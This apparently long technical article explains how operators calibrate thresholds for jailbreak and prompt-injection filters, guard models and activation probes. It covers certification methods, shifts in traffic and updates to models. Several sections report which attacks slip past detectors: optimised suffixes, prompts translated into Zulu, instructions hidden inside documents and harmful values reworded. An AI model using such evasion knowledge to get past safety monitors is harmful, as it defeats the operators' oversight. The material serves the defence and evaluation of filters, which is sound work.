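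Learn-then-Test covers settings that have no natural order, such as different instructions to a guard model. For each candidate setting, the operator tests the hypothesis that its error rate exceeds the limit, and keeps the candidate only if the test rejects that hypothesis. Each additional test adds a chance of keeping a candidate that exceeds the limit, so the operator must correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed failure probability by the number of candidates. Kotte avoids this division by testing thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious and stopping at the first failure.

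### When the filter cannot meet both limits

An operator can limit both false blocks and misses only if some threshold meets both limits. With the bell curves, a 1% limit on false blocks requires a τ of at least 2.33, while a 10% limit on misses requires a τ of at most 1.89. No threshold meets both limits, and more calibration data will not change that.

A filter can meet its limits on false blocks and missed attacks without the operator being able to prove it. If the miss limit is 30%, a filter that misses 20% of attacks at τ = 2.33 meets it. But with 1,000 benign prompts, the operator must raise τ to about 2.58 to certify the false-block limit with 95% confidence, and the filter then misses about 28% of attacks. In a test of 100 attacks, that is about 28 misses, while certifying the 30% limit requires no more than 22. With 10,000 benign prompts, τ needs to be only about 2.39. The filter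 then misses about 218 of 1,000 test attacks, below the 275 allowed for certification. Each certificate has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence.

Human review offers a way out. Let μ be the filter's miss rate without review, and let α be the limit on misses among the attacks it decides alone. If reviewers take a share h of the attacks, at best all of those would have been misses, which leaves μ − h misses among 1 − h attacks. Requiring (μ − h)/(1 − h) to be at most α gives

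h ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

In work on structured outputs such as extracted names and JSON fields, Kotte proves this minimum for any method that withholds some of its decisions. For the example service, cutting misses from 20% to 10% requires sending at least 11% of attacks to reviewers. On the bell curves, those attacks score between about 1.82 and 2.33, as do 2.4% of benign requests. The reviewers would read about 24,000 benign requests a day to find 111 attacks.

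### Monitoring an answer as the model writes it

For monitors that rescore an answer at every step, Schirmer and colleagues count the loss once per answer, so an answer with a false alarm at any step counts as one false alarm. In effect, each calibration answer contributes only its most suspicious score, and the limit on false alarms applies to the whole answer, however many checks the monitor makes.

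The average and high-confidence rules both kept false alarms within the limits in tests on two collections of harmful content. The guard model Llama Guard scored Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, and a small model trained to detect harm token by token scored FineHarm, a set of single exchanges. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the red-teaming conversations, where the guard had no training for the task.

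On solutions to math problems, both rules flagged wrong answers after about half the steps, earlier than a more elaborate sequential test did. One version of that test exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on one model, perhaps because it relies on estimated score distributions. The high-confidence rule caught fewer errors than the average rule, as expected given its stricter threshold.

Schirmer and colleagues also set limits on missed errors in the mathematics experiment. Missed errors stayed within the limits, but the false alarm rate was high when the limit was strict. They did not test this version on harmful content. They also don't report the sizes of their calibration sets, and the limits in one of their experiments ranged from 5% to 50%, so the results provide little evidence about how the method would perform with a 1% target.

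### Certified prompts for judges that give no score

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) set limits on missed attacks for guards that answer only "block" or "allow". These guards have no threshold τ to adjust, so they vary the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the guard what to block. Their simpler method writes 20 candidate prompts using training data, then applies Learn-then-Test to them on a separate set of attacks. From the prompts that pass, it picks the one that lets through the most benign inputs.

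The certification procedure allows a 10% chance of failure, divided equally among 20 candidate prompts, so each test gets 0.5%. On the Deepset dataset, which has 149 attacks for certification, a prompt can miss at most five attacks (3.4%) to be certified as meeting a 10% miss limit. A single prompt chosen in advance could miss up to nine, because its test would get the full 10%.

The experiments covered two judge models, two prompt-injection datasets and miss limits of 10%, 20% and 30%. The method certified no prompt in four of the 12 settings, including three of the four with a 10% limit. A second method, which uses the certification results to guide new rewrites, found a certified prompt in all 12. Reusing the same held-out attacks could make the search overfit to them. To limit this, the search first estimates a bound from training data and checks it against the held-out attacks. If they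 support the estimate, the search receives only the result that the estimate passed.

Every certified prompt met its miss limit on the test set. To check the second method further, Jawad and colleagues redrew the data for one dataset 50 times. With a 20% limit, the method certified a prompt in 49 draws, and all 49 prompts met the limit, with an average miss rate of 9%. So the certificates are conservative, at least when test attacks come from the same pool as the calibration attacks.

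Limiting misses can cause a severe rate of false blocks. With gpt-4o-mini as the judge, the prompt certified for a 10% miss limit on the BIPIA dataset blocked 42% of benign inputs. Even at a 30% miss limit it blocked 14%, which would be about 140,000 requests a day for the example service. Results on Deepset were much better. In one setting the judge blocked none of the 77 benign inputs, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-block rate of 3.8%. Jawad and colleagues leave joint control of misses and false blocks for later work.

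### Separate limits for the fields of a tool call

A filter can meet an overall limit on errors and still fail often in a small group of cases. AI agents act through tool calls, such as a request to send an email, with fields for the recipient, subject and body. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body but should never set the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a separate threshold for each kind of field. Its filter scores a field by how much more closely it resembles the untrusted text than it resembles the user's instructions.

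A limit of α on the violation rate across all fields still allows a rate of up to α/p in one kind of field, where p is that kind's share of all fields, because every violation could occur in that kind. Fields that name a target, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of fields in the study, so a 1% overall limit allows violations in about 8% of them. In one benchmark, a single threshold with a 10% overall limit let through every attacked target field, even though the overall violation rate was 2.9%.

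Setting a separate limit for each kind of field requires enough data of that kind. The study had only about 91 credential fields across all six models it tested, but needed roughly 300 to certify a 1% limit with 95% confidence. It therefore had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields, and the certificate applies only to the pooled group as a whole. The effective sample sizes may be even smaller, because fields from the same episode can be correlated.

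The same arithmetic applies to groups of users, such as biologists. Setting separate 1% limits for ten groups in the example service, with 95% confidence that all ten limits hold, would require at least 528 benign prompts from each group.

In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, no attack got a harmful value into a high-risk field when the filter used separate thresholds, compared with 39.7% of attacks without a defence. But the filter blocked or altered 30.6% of benign fields. Agents completed 35.1% of their tasks with no defence, 9.9% when the filter rejected flagged calls, and an estimated 25.2% when it replaced flagged values with trusted ones.

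The limit is also easy to misread because it applies to the share of all fields, attacked or not, that the attacker changed and the filter allowed. In the paper's benchmarks, attackers targeted roughly 85–94% of the target fields. If only one field in a thousand were under attack, a filter that let every attack through would satisfy a 1% limit. The paper notes that the guarantee depends on how common attacks are and offers a version calibrated on attacked fields alone, which an operator who rarely faces attacks would need.

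### New attacks and persistent attackers

A new attack method voids a guarantee on missed attacks, because the new attacks are not exchangeable with the calibration attacks. A guarantee on false blocks is unaffected, because it concerns only benign requests.

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, use conformal p-values to detect when a new attack method appears. For each known method, they compute how unusual an incoming attack looks compared with calibration prompts from that method. Their main detector averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm when no known method explains them for three steps in a row. They held out each of eleven attack methods in turn and tested streams of 1,000 attack prompts that switched to the held-out method halfway through. The main detector caught 45.8% of the switches, while a version that accumulates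 evidence over the whole stream caught 64.8%. Methods that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

When Qian and colleagues added these detectors to two existing jailbreak defences, the detectors intercepted another 7 to 10 percentage points of the attacks that had originally succeeded. The test replayed recorded streams and assumed that closer review of a flagged stream stops every attack in it. The p-values are valid for one prompt, averaged over calibration sets, but that guarantee does not extend to a long stream that reuses the same calibration data. An alarm can warn an operator that a miss certificate may no longer apply, but a new certificate requires labelled examples of the new attack.

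A persistent attacker can defeat a miss certificate by repeating known methods. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing and the attempts are independent, ten attempts succeed at least once 65% of the time. Jawad and colleagues tested this by giving an attacker up to 100 altered versions of each of 30 attacks. At most 7% of the attacks ever got past the prompt certified for a 10% miss rate, while 80% got past two prompts optimised without a miss limit. Because only 30 attacks were tested, the true figure for the certified prompt could be nearly 20%. That prompt also blocked 42% of benign inputs.

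Rahman and colleagues tested attackers who avoid copying the harmful value word for word from the text the agent reads. Under these attacks, one of their scores ranked target fields worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.39. A threshold fixed before these attacks let through violations in 4.8% of target fields on average, and up to 60% in the worst case, against a 2% limit. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought violations below the limit, to 0.04%, but only by blocking or altering 84% of benign fields.

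### New kinds of benign requests

Changes in benign traffic can break the guarantee on false blocks. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* set a cutoff that produced no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two AI agents. If the replies were independent, that would support an upper limit of about 1.6% on the false-alert rate, with 95% confidence. The cutoff flagged 7.8% of one agent's legitimate replies and 35.9% of the other's when the request templates and source formats were new. For the first agent, the stricter cutoff also reduced correct detections from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

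Bista and colleagues state that the average false-block rate is at most α + ε if the calibration and future distributions of legitimate emails differ by at most ε in total variation. This condition means that no event's probability differs by more than ε between the two distributions. Suppose 2% of the example service's benign traffic switches to a new kind of request that always scores above τ, while the other 98% stays the same. The false-block rate then rises from 1% to about 3%, or roughly 30,000 requests a day.

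## Why does a threshold set on test data miss its target on real traffic?

A threshold set on test data misses its target when the requests a service receives score differently from the requests in the test data. Chance contributes too, but the gaps in published tests are often several times larger than chance can explain.

### Benign shift and attack shift

A benign shift is a change in the scores of legitimate requests, which affects only the false-block rate. An attack shift is a change in the scores of attacks, which affects only the miss rate. If attacks become more or less common but their scores don't change, both rates stay the same, although the share of blocks that are correct changes.

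A benign shift doesn't require any new kind of request. The false-block rate is an average over the kinds of request a service receives, weighted by how common each kind is:

false-block rate = Σ (share of benign traffic × false-block rate for that kind)

A filter can block different kinds of benign requests at very different rates. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that activation probes with a threshold of 0.5 blocked 0.4% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and 17.4% of emails from the Enron corpus. Suppose 5% of the example service's benign requests resemble the emails and the rest resemble Dolly. The filter then blocks about 1.25% of benign requests, or 12,500 a day. If the email share rises to 20%, the filter blocks 3.8%, or 38,000 a day, even though the filter and its threshold haven't changed.

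The service has a good chance of noticing when a benign shift raises its false-block rate. At a 1% false-block rate and 80% detection, it blocks 10,790 requests a day. If the false-block rate triples, the total rises to about 30,800, and anyone who reads a sample of the blocked requests will find that nearly all are harmless.

An attack shift is much harder to notice. If detection falls from 80% to 40%, the service blocks 400 fewer requests a day, but a fall of just 0.04 percentage points in the false-block rate would reduce the total by the same amount. The change does not appear in benign data at all, and looking for it by reading passed requests is impractical because so few of them are attacks. The proportion is about one in 4,900 before the shift and one in 1,650 after it, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 passed requests would find 0.2 attacks on average before the shift and 0.6 after it.

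### Curated prompts and real users

*Beyond AUROC* contains a direct measurement of a benign shift. The researchers set thresholds on 200 Dolly prompts with a target false-block rate of 5%, then applied them to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals:

- MTK looks at which benign and malicious reference prompts lie closest to the new prompt in each layer of the model, and scores how unusual that pattern is.
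- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients (the changes to the model's weights that the prompt would call for in training) with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the same reference prompts that MTK uses.

They also tested a baseline that uses only the text and measures its perplexity, which is how unlikely the wording is according to a language model. They ran all five on four chat models (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) and twelve families of jailbreaks.

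| Detector | False blocks on ToxicChat, range over four models | Detection on Llama-2, τ from Dolly | Detection on Llama-2, τ from ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6% to 27.2% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 12.4% to 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% to 30.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6% to 9.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2% to 17.4% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

With a 5% target, the example service would plan for about 50,000 false blocks a day, but at MTK's rates it would have between 116,000 and 272,000.

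Some overshoot is normal with 200 calibration prompts, as the 2.4% to 8.6% range in Samaraweera and Shekhar's watermark splits showed. The researchers therefore compared each rate with a limit of about 9%, which a rate should exceed by chance only 5% of the time. Sixteen of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded it, and most still did after a correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers also set MTK's threshold on samples of ToxicChat prompts the same size as the Dolly sample. Those thresholds blocked fewer ToxicChat prompts than the Dolly threshold did, so sample size does not explain the gap.

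The Dolly thresholds did about as badly on WildChat, exceeding the target in 19 of the 20 combinations. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed little, so a few hidden attacks among the supposedly benign prompts are not the cause. ToxicChat thresholds worked better on WildChat than Dolly thresholds did, and WildChat thresholds worked better than Dolly thresholds on ToxicChat, though neither set hit the target exactly.

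Part of the gap arises because MTK and the linear probe use other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text, so they give new Dolly prompts especially low scores. A threshold based on those scores is too low for prompts from other sources. The same could happen to any operator who calibrates on data from a source also used to train the filter. This cannot explain the whole gap, because the perplexity baseline uses no reference prompts and still blocked at least 12.2% of ToxicChat prompts.

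The last two columns of the table show that a shift in benign prompts can also inflate a filter's detection rate. With the Dolly threshold, MTK catches 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 but also blocks 23.6% of real users' benign prompts. After the researchers reset the threshold on ToxicChat, false blocks fell to about 5% and detection fell to 57.0%. Anyone who measured false blocks on Dolly and detection on the jailbreaks would have seen about 5% and 96.5%, but no threshold gives both rates on real traffic.

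### Families of attack that fall below the corrected threshold

The 57.0% is an average over twelve families, and detection rates varied widely among them. On Llama-2, MTK with its ToxicChat threshold caught 93.6% of AutoDAN attacks, which evolve a jailbreak template by trial and error, but only 3.4% of requests translated into Zulu. Which attacks it missed most often also depended on the underlying model. On Mistral, MTK caught 68.8% of the Zulu prompts and 10.8% of AutoDAN attacks.

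The most striking case is SAA, a family of attacks that wraps a harmful request in a template and adds an optimised suffix. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false-block rate of 5.4%, and 100% at 7.6%. The two false-block rates differ by only 11 benign prompts out of 500. If benign and SAA scores followed bell curves of equal width with the measured AUROC of 0.942, MTK would catch about 73% of SAA prompts at the 5.4% rate. The SAA prompts in this test all made the same underlying request, so they scored almost alike, and most fell slightly below τ.

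Unless the test data included SAA, an operator with a 5% false-block target would not know that a rate about two percentage points higher would catch nearly every SAA prompt. A threshold set on 200 prompts from the right distribution has a 95% range of 2.4% to 8.4% for its false-block rate, so chance could produce either rate. Two operators could follow the same procedure, and one would catch nearly every SAA prompt while the other missed nearly all of them.

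Lowering τ slightly would not help on Llama-3, where MTK caught 0.2% of SAA prompts and the miss was stable. The researchers also built 850 SAA prompts with different harmful requests, to check that the result did not depend on a single request. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 93.5% and 96.9%, so the suffix hides requests the detector would otherwise recognise. The perplexity baseline, the weakest of the five overall, caught every prompt in the original SAA set on three of the four models, because the suffixes make the text look strange.

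Changing the reference prompts affected these results more than any reasonable change in τ could. When the researchers replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with SAA-style ones and reset the threshold, detection of SAA on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

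At the example service's 1% target, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% detection across the families on any model. Detection would probably be lower against a determined attacker, since all the attacks were published prompts and nobody adapted them to the detector.

### Legitimate replies that copy their source

Small changes in wording and format can cause a benign shift. The filter in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* measures how closely an AI agent's reply repeats the records the agent has read, in order to catch hidden instructions that copy themselves from one agent to the next. Its calibrated cutoff raised no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two agents, but then flagged 7.8% of one agent's replies to new requests and 35.9% of the other's.

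Both sets had the same mix of tasks, with replies split equally among four types: ordinary acknowledgements, quotations, paraphrases and replies that reused a template. Only the wording of the requests and the format of the source records changed. In an earlier run where the calibration and test requests shared templates, the calibrated cutoff raised no false alerts on the test replies. The later experiment changed templates and formats together, so it cannot show which change mattered more.

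The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template behave almost identically, they count as only about 24 independent observations, and zero alerts among 24 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 12%. The 7.8% could then be mostly chance, but the 35.9% is too high for that.

This filter is especially sensitive to the type of task because it detects copying, which some users legitimately ask for. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged no ordinary acknowledgements but flagged every quotation and template reply that contained the full source text (30 from one agent and 93 from the other). Half the test tasks called for copying, so the overall rates are a poor guide to ordinary email, where copying may be much rarer.

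### Attacks that score like harmless text

Biswas measured both kinds of shift with three prompt-injection detectors. Each threshold allowed 1% false blocks on a set of direct prompts and then stayed fixed. The table gives the miss rate first and the false-block rate second:

| Test data | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, 86M parameters | Prompt-Guard-2, 22M parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts, used to set τ | 55%, 1% | 53%, 1% | 84%, 1% |
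| Jailbreak prompts | 14%, 1% | 1%, 17% | 8%, 20% |
| Harmful instructions inside documents | 65%, 40% | 22%, 15% | 90%, 3% |
| Hijacking instructions inside documents | 69%, 40% | 69%, 15% | 97%, 3% |
| Benign prompts with words typical of attacks | no attacks, 46% | no attacks, 19% | no attacks, 13% |

A hijacking instruction changes what the model does without adding harmful content, for example by making it answer in emoji. Even before any shift, the detectors also missed more than half of the direct attacks at the 1% target. Some of the lowest miss rates came with far more false blocks than planned. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 missed only 1% of jailbreaks, but it blocked 17% of the benign prompts in the same dataset.

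Biswas also measured how harmless each detector rated the attacks it missed, by averaging one minus the score over the misses. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, the result was between 0.99 and 1.00. This is partly because a miss has to score below τ, so with a τ of 0.004 the average cannot be lower than 0.996. But the scores were also lower than the threshold alone requires, averaging roughly 0.001 to 0.007, or between a thirtieth and a half of τ.

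A modest cut in τ recovers few missed attacks, because it catches only those that score between the new τ and the old one. ProtectAI-v2 has a τ of 0.028, and the hijacking attacks it missed scored 0.007 on average. Cutting τ by a fifth, to 0.022, still leaves it at about three times that average. A cut to 0.007 would catch many of the missed attacks, but benign documents score in that range too. At the original τ, the detector already blocked 40% of benign documents and only 31% of hijacking attacks. Its AUROC on this data was 0.42, so a random benign document outscored a random attack more often than not, and no choice of τ makes such a filter useful.

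Moving the threshold to restore the 1% target makes detection worse. When Biswas reset τ on the benign documents, ProtectAI-v2's threshold rose to the top of the scale and its miss rate on hijacking attacks rose from 69% to 99%. For the larger Prompt-Guard-2, the miss rate rose from 69% to 96% on hijacking instructions and from 22% to 68% on harmful ones. As with MTK, the fixed threshold had looked better than it was because it blocked so many benign inputs.

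A controlled experiment suggests why the scores are so low. ProtectAI-v2 gave benign-sounding instructions an average score of 0.523 on their own and 0.070 inside a document. The harmless text around an instruction seems to lower this detector's score for it. Length was not the reason, because adding 600 characters of ordinary document text around the instruction gave a score of 0.007, while the same amount of meaningless padding gave 0.600. Prompt-Guard-2 scored benign-sounding instructions near zero wherever they appeared.

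Biswas ran the document attacks on two small open models with no other defence, and 41% to 43% of the attacks worked. Those that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

For one other filter, the main problem may have been where τ was set. Biswas asked a general language model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether each input contained an injection and used its probability of "yes" as the score. On hijacking attacks, the filter missed 80.5% but had an AUROC of 0.909. It blocked only 0.1% of benign documents, a tenth of the 1% allowed, so τ could be lowered. Biswas calls this purely a failure of the threshold, which seems too generous to the filter. If the scores for attacks and benign documents followed bell curves of equal width with that AUROC, a threshold that blocked exactly 1% of benign documents would still miss about 67% of the attacks.

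All the document attacks came from one collection, BIPIA, and appeared at the end of the text, so the miss rates may differ for other documents and positions.

### Testing on a dataset the filter has never seen

Ordinary test sets hide these problems because they usually come from the same sources as the training data. Leave-one-dataset-out testing avoids this. The evaluator trains the filter on all the datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until every dataset has been left out once.

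Fomin tested activation probes on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. For probes on Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets before splitting them, but 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four models, ordinary cross-validation overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

The ordinary method lets the probe succeed by recognising datasets. Seven of the 18 datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts, so a probe that can tell an Enron email from a jailbreak prompt by its format can label those prompts correctly without learning anything about attacks. A simple classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy using the model's internal state, and with nearly 97% using a more interpretable version of it. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, including training the probe to ignore the source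 and removing the directions that identify it, and the best raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

The AUROC of 0.912 pools the scores from all the held-out datasets, so it also compares attacks in one dataset with benign prompts in another. It falls when scores are generally higher in some datasets than in others, which also makes a single threshold unreliable. Results at a fixed threshold show this more directly. At 0.5, detection ranged from 43% on HarmBench to 99% on InjecAgent, two datasets that contain only attacks. On a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, the probe caught none of the InjecAgent attacks.

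The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on two of the datasets to 0.73 on another. Some of this range reflects the datasets' different proportions of attacks. BIPIA, one of the two at 0.01, is 95% attacks, so false blocks hardly affect its F1 and a very low threshold scores best. But the other dataset at 0.01 is only 37% attacks, so the proportions do not explain the whole range.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a new probe in each round, so the filter changes along with the test data. It estimates how well the whole procedure of training and choosing a threshold performs on an unfamiliar source. An operator who buys a finished filter cannot retrain it, but can still set τ on some sources and measure both error rates on the rest.

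### The spread of source-specific thresholds

*Gate AI*, the evaluation of a commercial guard, defines a measure that needs no retraining. For each source s, the evaluator finds the threshold τₛ that gives the target false-block rate on that source alone, then calculates how far these thresholds spread around the shared one:

spread = standard deviation of (τₛ − τ) over all sources

A shared threshold suits every source about equally well when the spread between sources is small, but with a large spread the threshold blocks too much on some sources and lets through more than intended on others.

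The measure has some weaknesses. It misses any shift that all sources share, because subtracting the same τ from every τₛ does not change the standard deviation. If every source needed a threshold 0.2 higher than the shared one, the spread would be zero. The measure can only use sources that contain benign prompts, and it is noisy when they contain few. The deepset source has 399 benign prompts, so its 1% threshold depends on about four of them. The spread is also in units of score, so a larger spread does not necessarily mean that more decisions change.

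The guard's cross-validation illustrates that last problem. Five random splits of the same data gave thresholds between 0.20 and 0.65, although the F1 scores were between 98.5% and 98.7%. Those thresholds were chosen to maximise F1 instead of to meet a target rate, but they show that thresholds can vary widely without any shift in the data and with little effect on performance.

The false-block rate on each source at the shared threshold is more useful to an operator. At a pooled rate of 1.0%, the guard blocked 1.4% of the benign prompts from WildGuard and 2.7% of those from NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks. Biswas's detectors blocked 13% to 46% of NotInject, but the comparison favours the guard because it was trained on other NotInject prompts. When the evaluators held out whole datasets, the guard did much worse than average on ilion-bench. They attribute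 this to the dataset's role-playing structure.

A shift can also change how many cases a filter leaves for people to decide. *UniGuard* tuned its guard's confidence threshold on familiar kinds of input so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases itself. It then tested the guard on records of agents using tools and on cases to be judged against a policy supplied with the input. A version trained without the calibration step decided only 34% to 42% of these cases, while the full version decided 73% to 78%.

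If the example service sent every undecided request to review, it would plan for at most 200,000 reviews a day. It would actually get 581,000 to 659,000 at the uncalibrated version's rates and 217,000 to 267,000 at the full version's. The full version's workload was steadier, but it was less accurate on the cases it decided. On the agent records, its F1 for those cases was 75.0%, compared with 87.5% for the version that decided only the easiest third.

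### Public datasets as stand-ins for live traffic

ToxicChat and WildChat represent live traffic better than Dolly does, because their prompts came from real users. But those users were talking to general chatbots. A coding assistant or a hospital's help desk receives different requests, so a threshold that transfers from ToxicChat to WildChat may not transfer to those settings. WildChat's benign labels also come from automatic classifiers, so when a filter blocks an attack that those classifiers missed, the block is counted as false.

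Leave-one-dataset-out results depend just as much on the choice of datasets. Fomin notes that the method understates the gap in deployment when the datasets were built in similar ways, and can err in either direction when the datasets don't resemble the traffic. About a tenth of the prompts in that benchmark, all of them benign, had exact copies in another dataset, so a held-out benign dataset sometimes shared prompts with the probe's training data.

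Other kinds of input are mostly missing from public collections. *Gate AI* lists very long documents, less common languages, and legal, clinical and financial text among the gaps in its own 16 benchmarks. It also lists attacks that lie dormant in an agent's memory and take effect during a later, unrelated request. A test that scores each prompt separately cannot represent these attacks. The language models on which filters are built have probably been trained on many public attack datasets, so a filter may recognise the published examples better than new attacks of the same kind.

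An operator can correct much of the mismatch in benign traffic by sampling the service's own requests, which contain the right topics, formats and repeat users in the right proportions. The same sample helps little with attacks, because a random 10,000 requests from the example service would contain only about ten, and someone would have to read the requests to find them.

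## What happens to the threshold when the model behind the filter is updated?

If a filter takes its scores from inside the language model it protects, replacing that model can change the false-block rate, even if the traffic stays the same and the operator calibrated the threshold on the service's own requests. A guard model that reads only prompts avoids this problem, because its score for a prompt stays the same until someone updates the guard. A filter that reads the model's answers is partly affected, because a new model writes different answers.

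### How an activation probe gets its score

As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers, usually from one layer and averaged over several tokens. Most probes are linear. For a list of activations x, the score is

score = w · x + b

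Here w holds one weight for each activation, learned from labelled prompts, and b is a constant. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage filter that starts with a probe and adds only about 1% to the total computation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their research informed the probes Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

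A probe's weights and threshold are both specific to one model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), for example, tests a probe that runs on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4 and is calibrated to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Another model would produce different activations for the same conversations, so the share scoring above the threshold τ could be anything. If the new model has a different number of activations per layer, the probe fails to run and the operator notices at once. If the number is the same, the probe keeps producing scores that look normal.

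How much the scores change depends on the direction in which the activations move. Movement perpendicular to w leaves the score unchanged (Tsatsos, 2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). A model has thousands of activations per layer, so nearly all of a typical change is perpendicular to w, but the small remainder can be enough to matter. Shire and Kim fine-tuned one model briefly on general instructions and, separately, on safety data. The safety data moved the average benign prompt 51 units overall (in standard deviations of the activations) and about 2.1 units along w, compared with 29 and about 0.04 for the general instructions.

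### A shift and a stretch, worked through

On the bell curve used earlier for benign scores, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a τ of 2.326 blocks 1% of benign requests. Suppose an update adds 0.5 to every score. The filter now blocks benign requests whose old score was at least 1.826, which is 3.4% of them. If the update also stretches the scores to a standard deviation of 1.2, the cutoff on the old scale is (2.326 − 0.5)/1.2, or 1.52, and the filter blocks 6.4%. False blocks at the example service would rise from about 10,000 a day to 34,000 in the first case and 64,000 in the second.

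The same update does more relative damage at a stricter target, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster the further out it goes:

| Target rate | After a shift of 0.5 | After the shift and a spread of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 17.0% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 6.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 1.5% |

If attack scores shift and stretch in the same way, detection rises from 80% to about 95%, and AUROC doesn't change. A shift of 0.5 in the other direction would cut false blocks to about 2,400 a day and detection to 63%. The service would then miss about 365 attacks a day instead of 200, and the only visible sign would be fewer complaints.

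### Eighteen tests on public models

Shire and Kim measured how often this happens with real updates. They took 16 pairs of public models with up to 9 billion parameters, each pair an older and a newer version of the same model. For each pair, they trained a probe on the older model to recognise harmful prompts, set the threshold τ to block 1% of benign prompts, and applied the same probe and τ to the newer model. They tested two pairs on two datasets and the rest on one, for a total of 18 test cells.

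They trained each probe with five random seeds, because a single probe might be unusual. They also split the benign prompts at random 1,000 times, using one part to set τ and the other to measure the false-block rate, and averaged the results. With only one split, an unlucky calibration set could have been mistaken for an effect of the update.

The first phase had nine cells, and the false-block rate at least doubled in eight of them. In the second phase, also nine cells, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The table shows a selection:

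| Update | False-block rate, after ÷ before | Detection, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *First phase* | | | |
| Mistral-7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41%, 68% | 0.920, 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42%, 57% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37%, 43% | 0.909, 0.913 |
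| *Second phase* | | | |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first instruction tuning | 5.9 | 71%, 90% | 0.973, 0.976 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 83%, 81% | 0.987, 0.987 |

A base model has only learned to predict text, and an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions. The first row is the rise from 1.01% to 15.12% mentioned earlier, which also came with the largest change in AUROC, a fall of 0.0058. (The table gives 17.4 because it averages the ratios from the separate splits.)

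Detection rose in all ten cells where false blocks at least doubled, so the harm from those updates fell on users whose legitimate requests were blocked. The Mistral-7B-Instruct update is more worrying because, at its rates, the example service would miss 635 attacks a day instead of 262, while false blocks would fall from about 10,000 to 550. One such case in 18 is too few to estimate how common this is.

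After some updates, harmless prompts with alarming words were flagged far more often. On XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process, the share of safe prompts flagged at one middle layer of Mistral rose from 5% to 48% after the update from the base model to the instruct model.

The count of eight in nine is less reliable than the largest individual results, because Shire and Kim chose doubling as their cutoff after seeing the first scores. In four of the ten cells that doubled, the range over the 1,000 splits also included ratios below two. Hardware probably did not cause the doubling, since running the same Mistral weights on two types of graphics card changed the false-block rate by less than 1%.

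At a 5% target, the rate at least doubled in only five of the 18 cells. Five other cells doubled at the 1% target, with ratios of 2.1 to 3.2, but not at 5%, where their ratios were 1.6 to 1.8. The bell-curve table shows the same pattern. This doesn't make a looser target safe, because a rise from 5% to 8% adds more false blocks than a rise from 1% to 3%.

### Why the two phases cannot be compared

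Several things changed between the two phases at once, so the results do not establish that turning a base model into an instruct model disturbs a probe while later updates mostly do not. In the first phase, every update started from a base model, and the models before and after the update both received the plain prompt. In the second, nearly all the models were instruct models that received the prompt in their own chat format, the markers and standing instructions that surround a user's message. The second phase also used more calibration prompts and, unlike the first, chose its updates by a rule fixed in advance.

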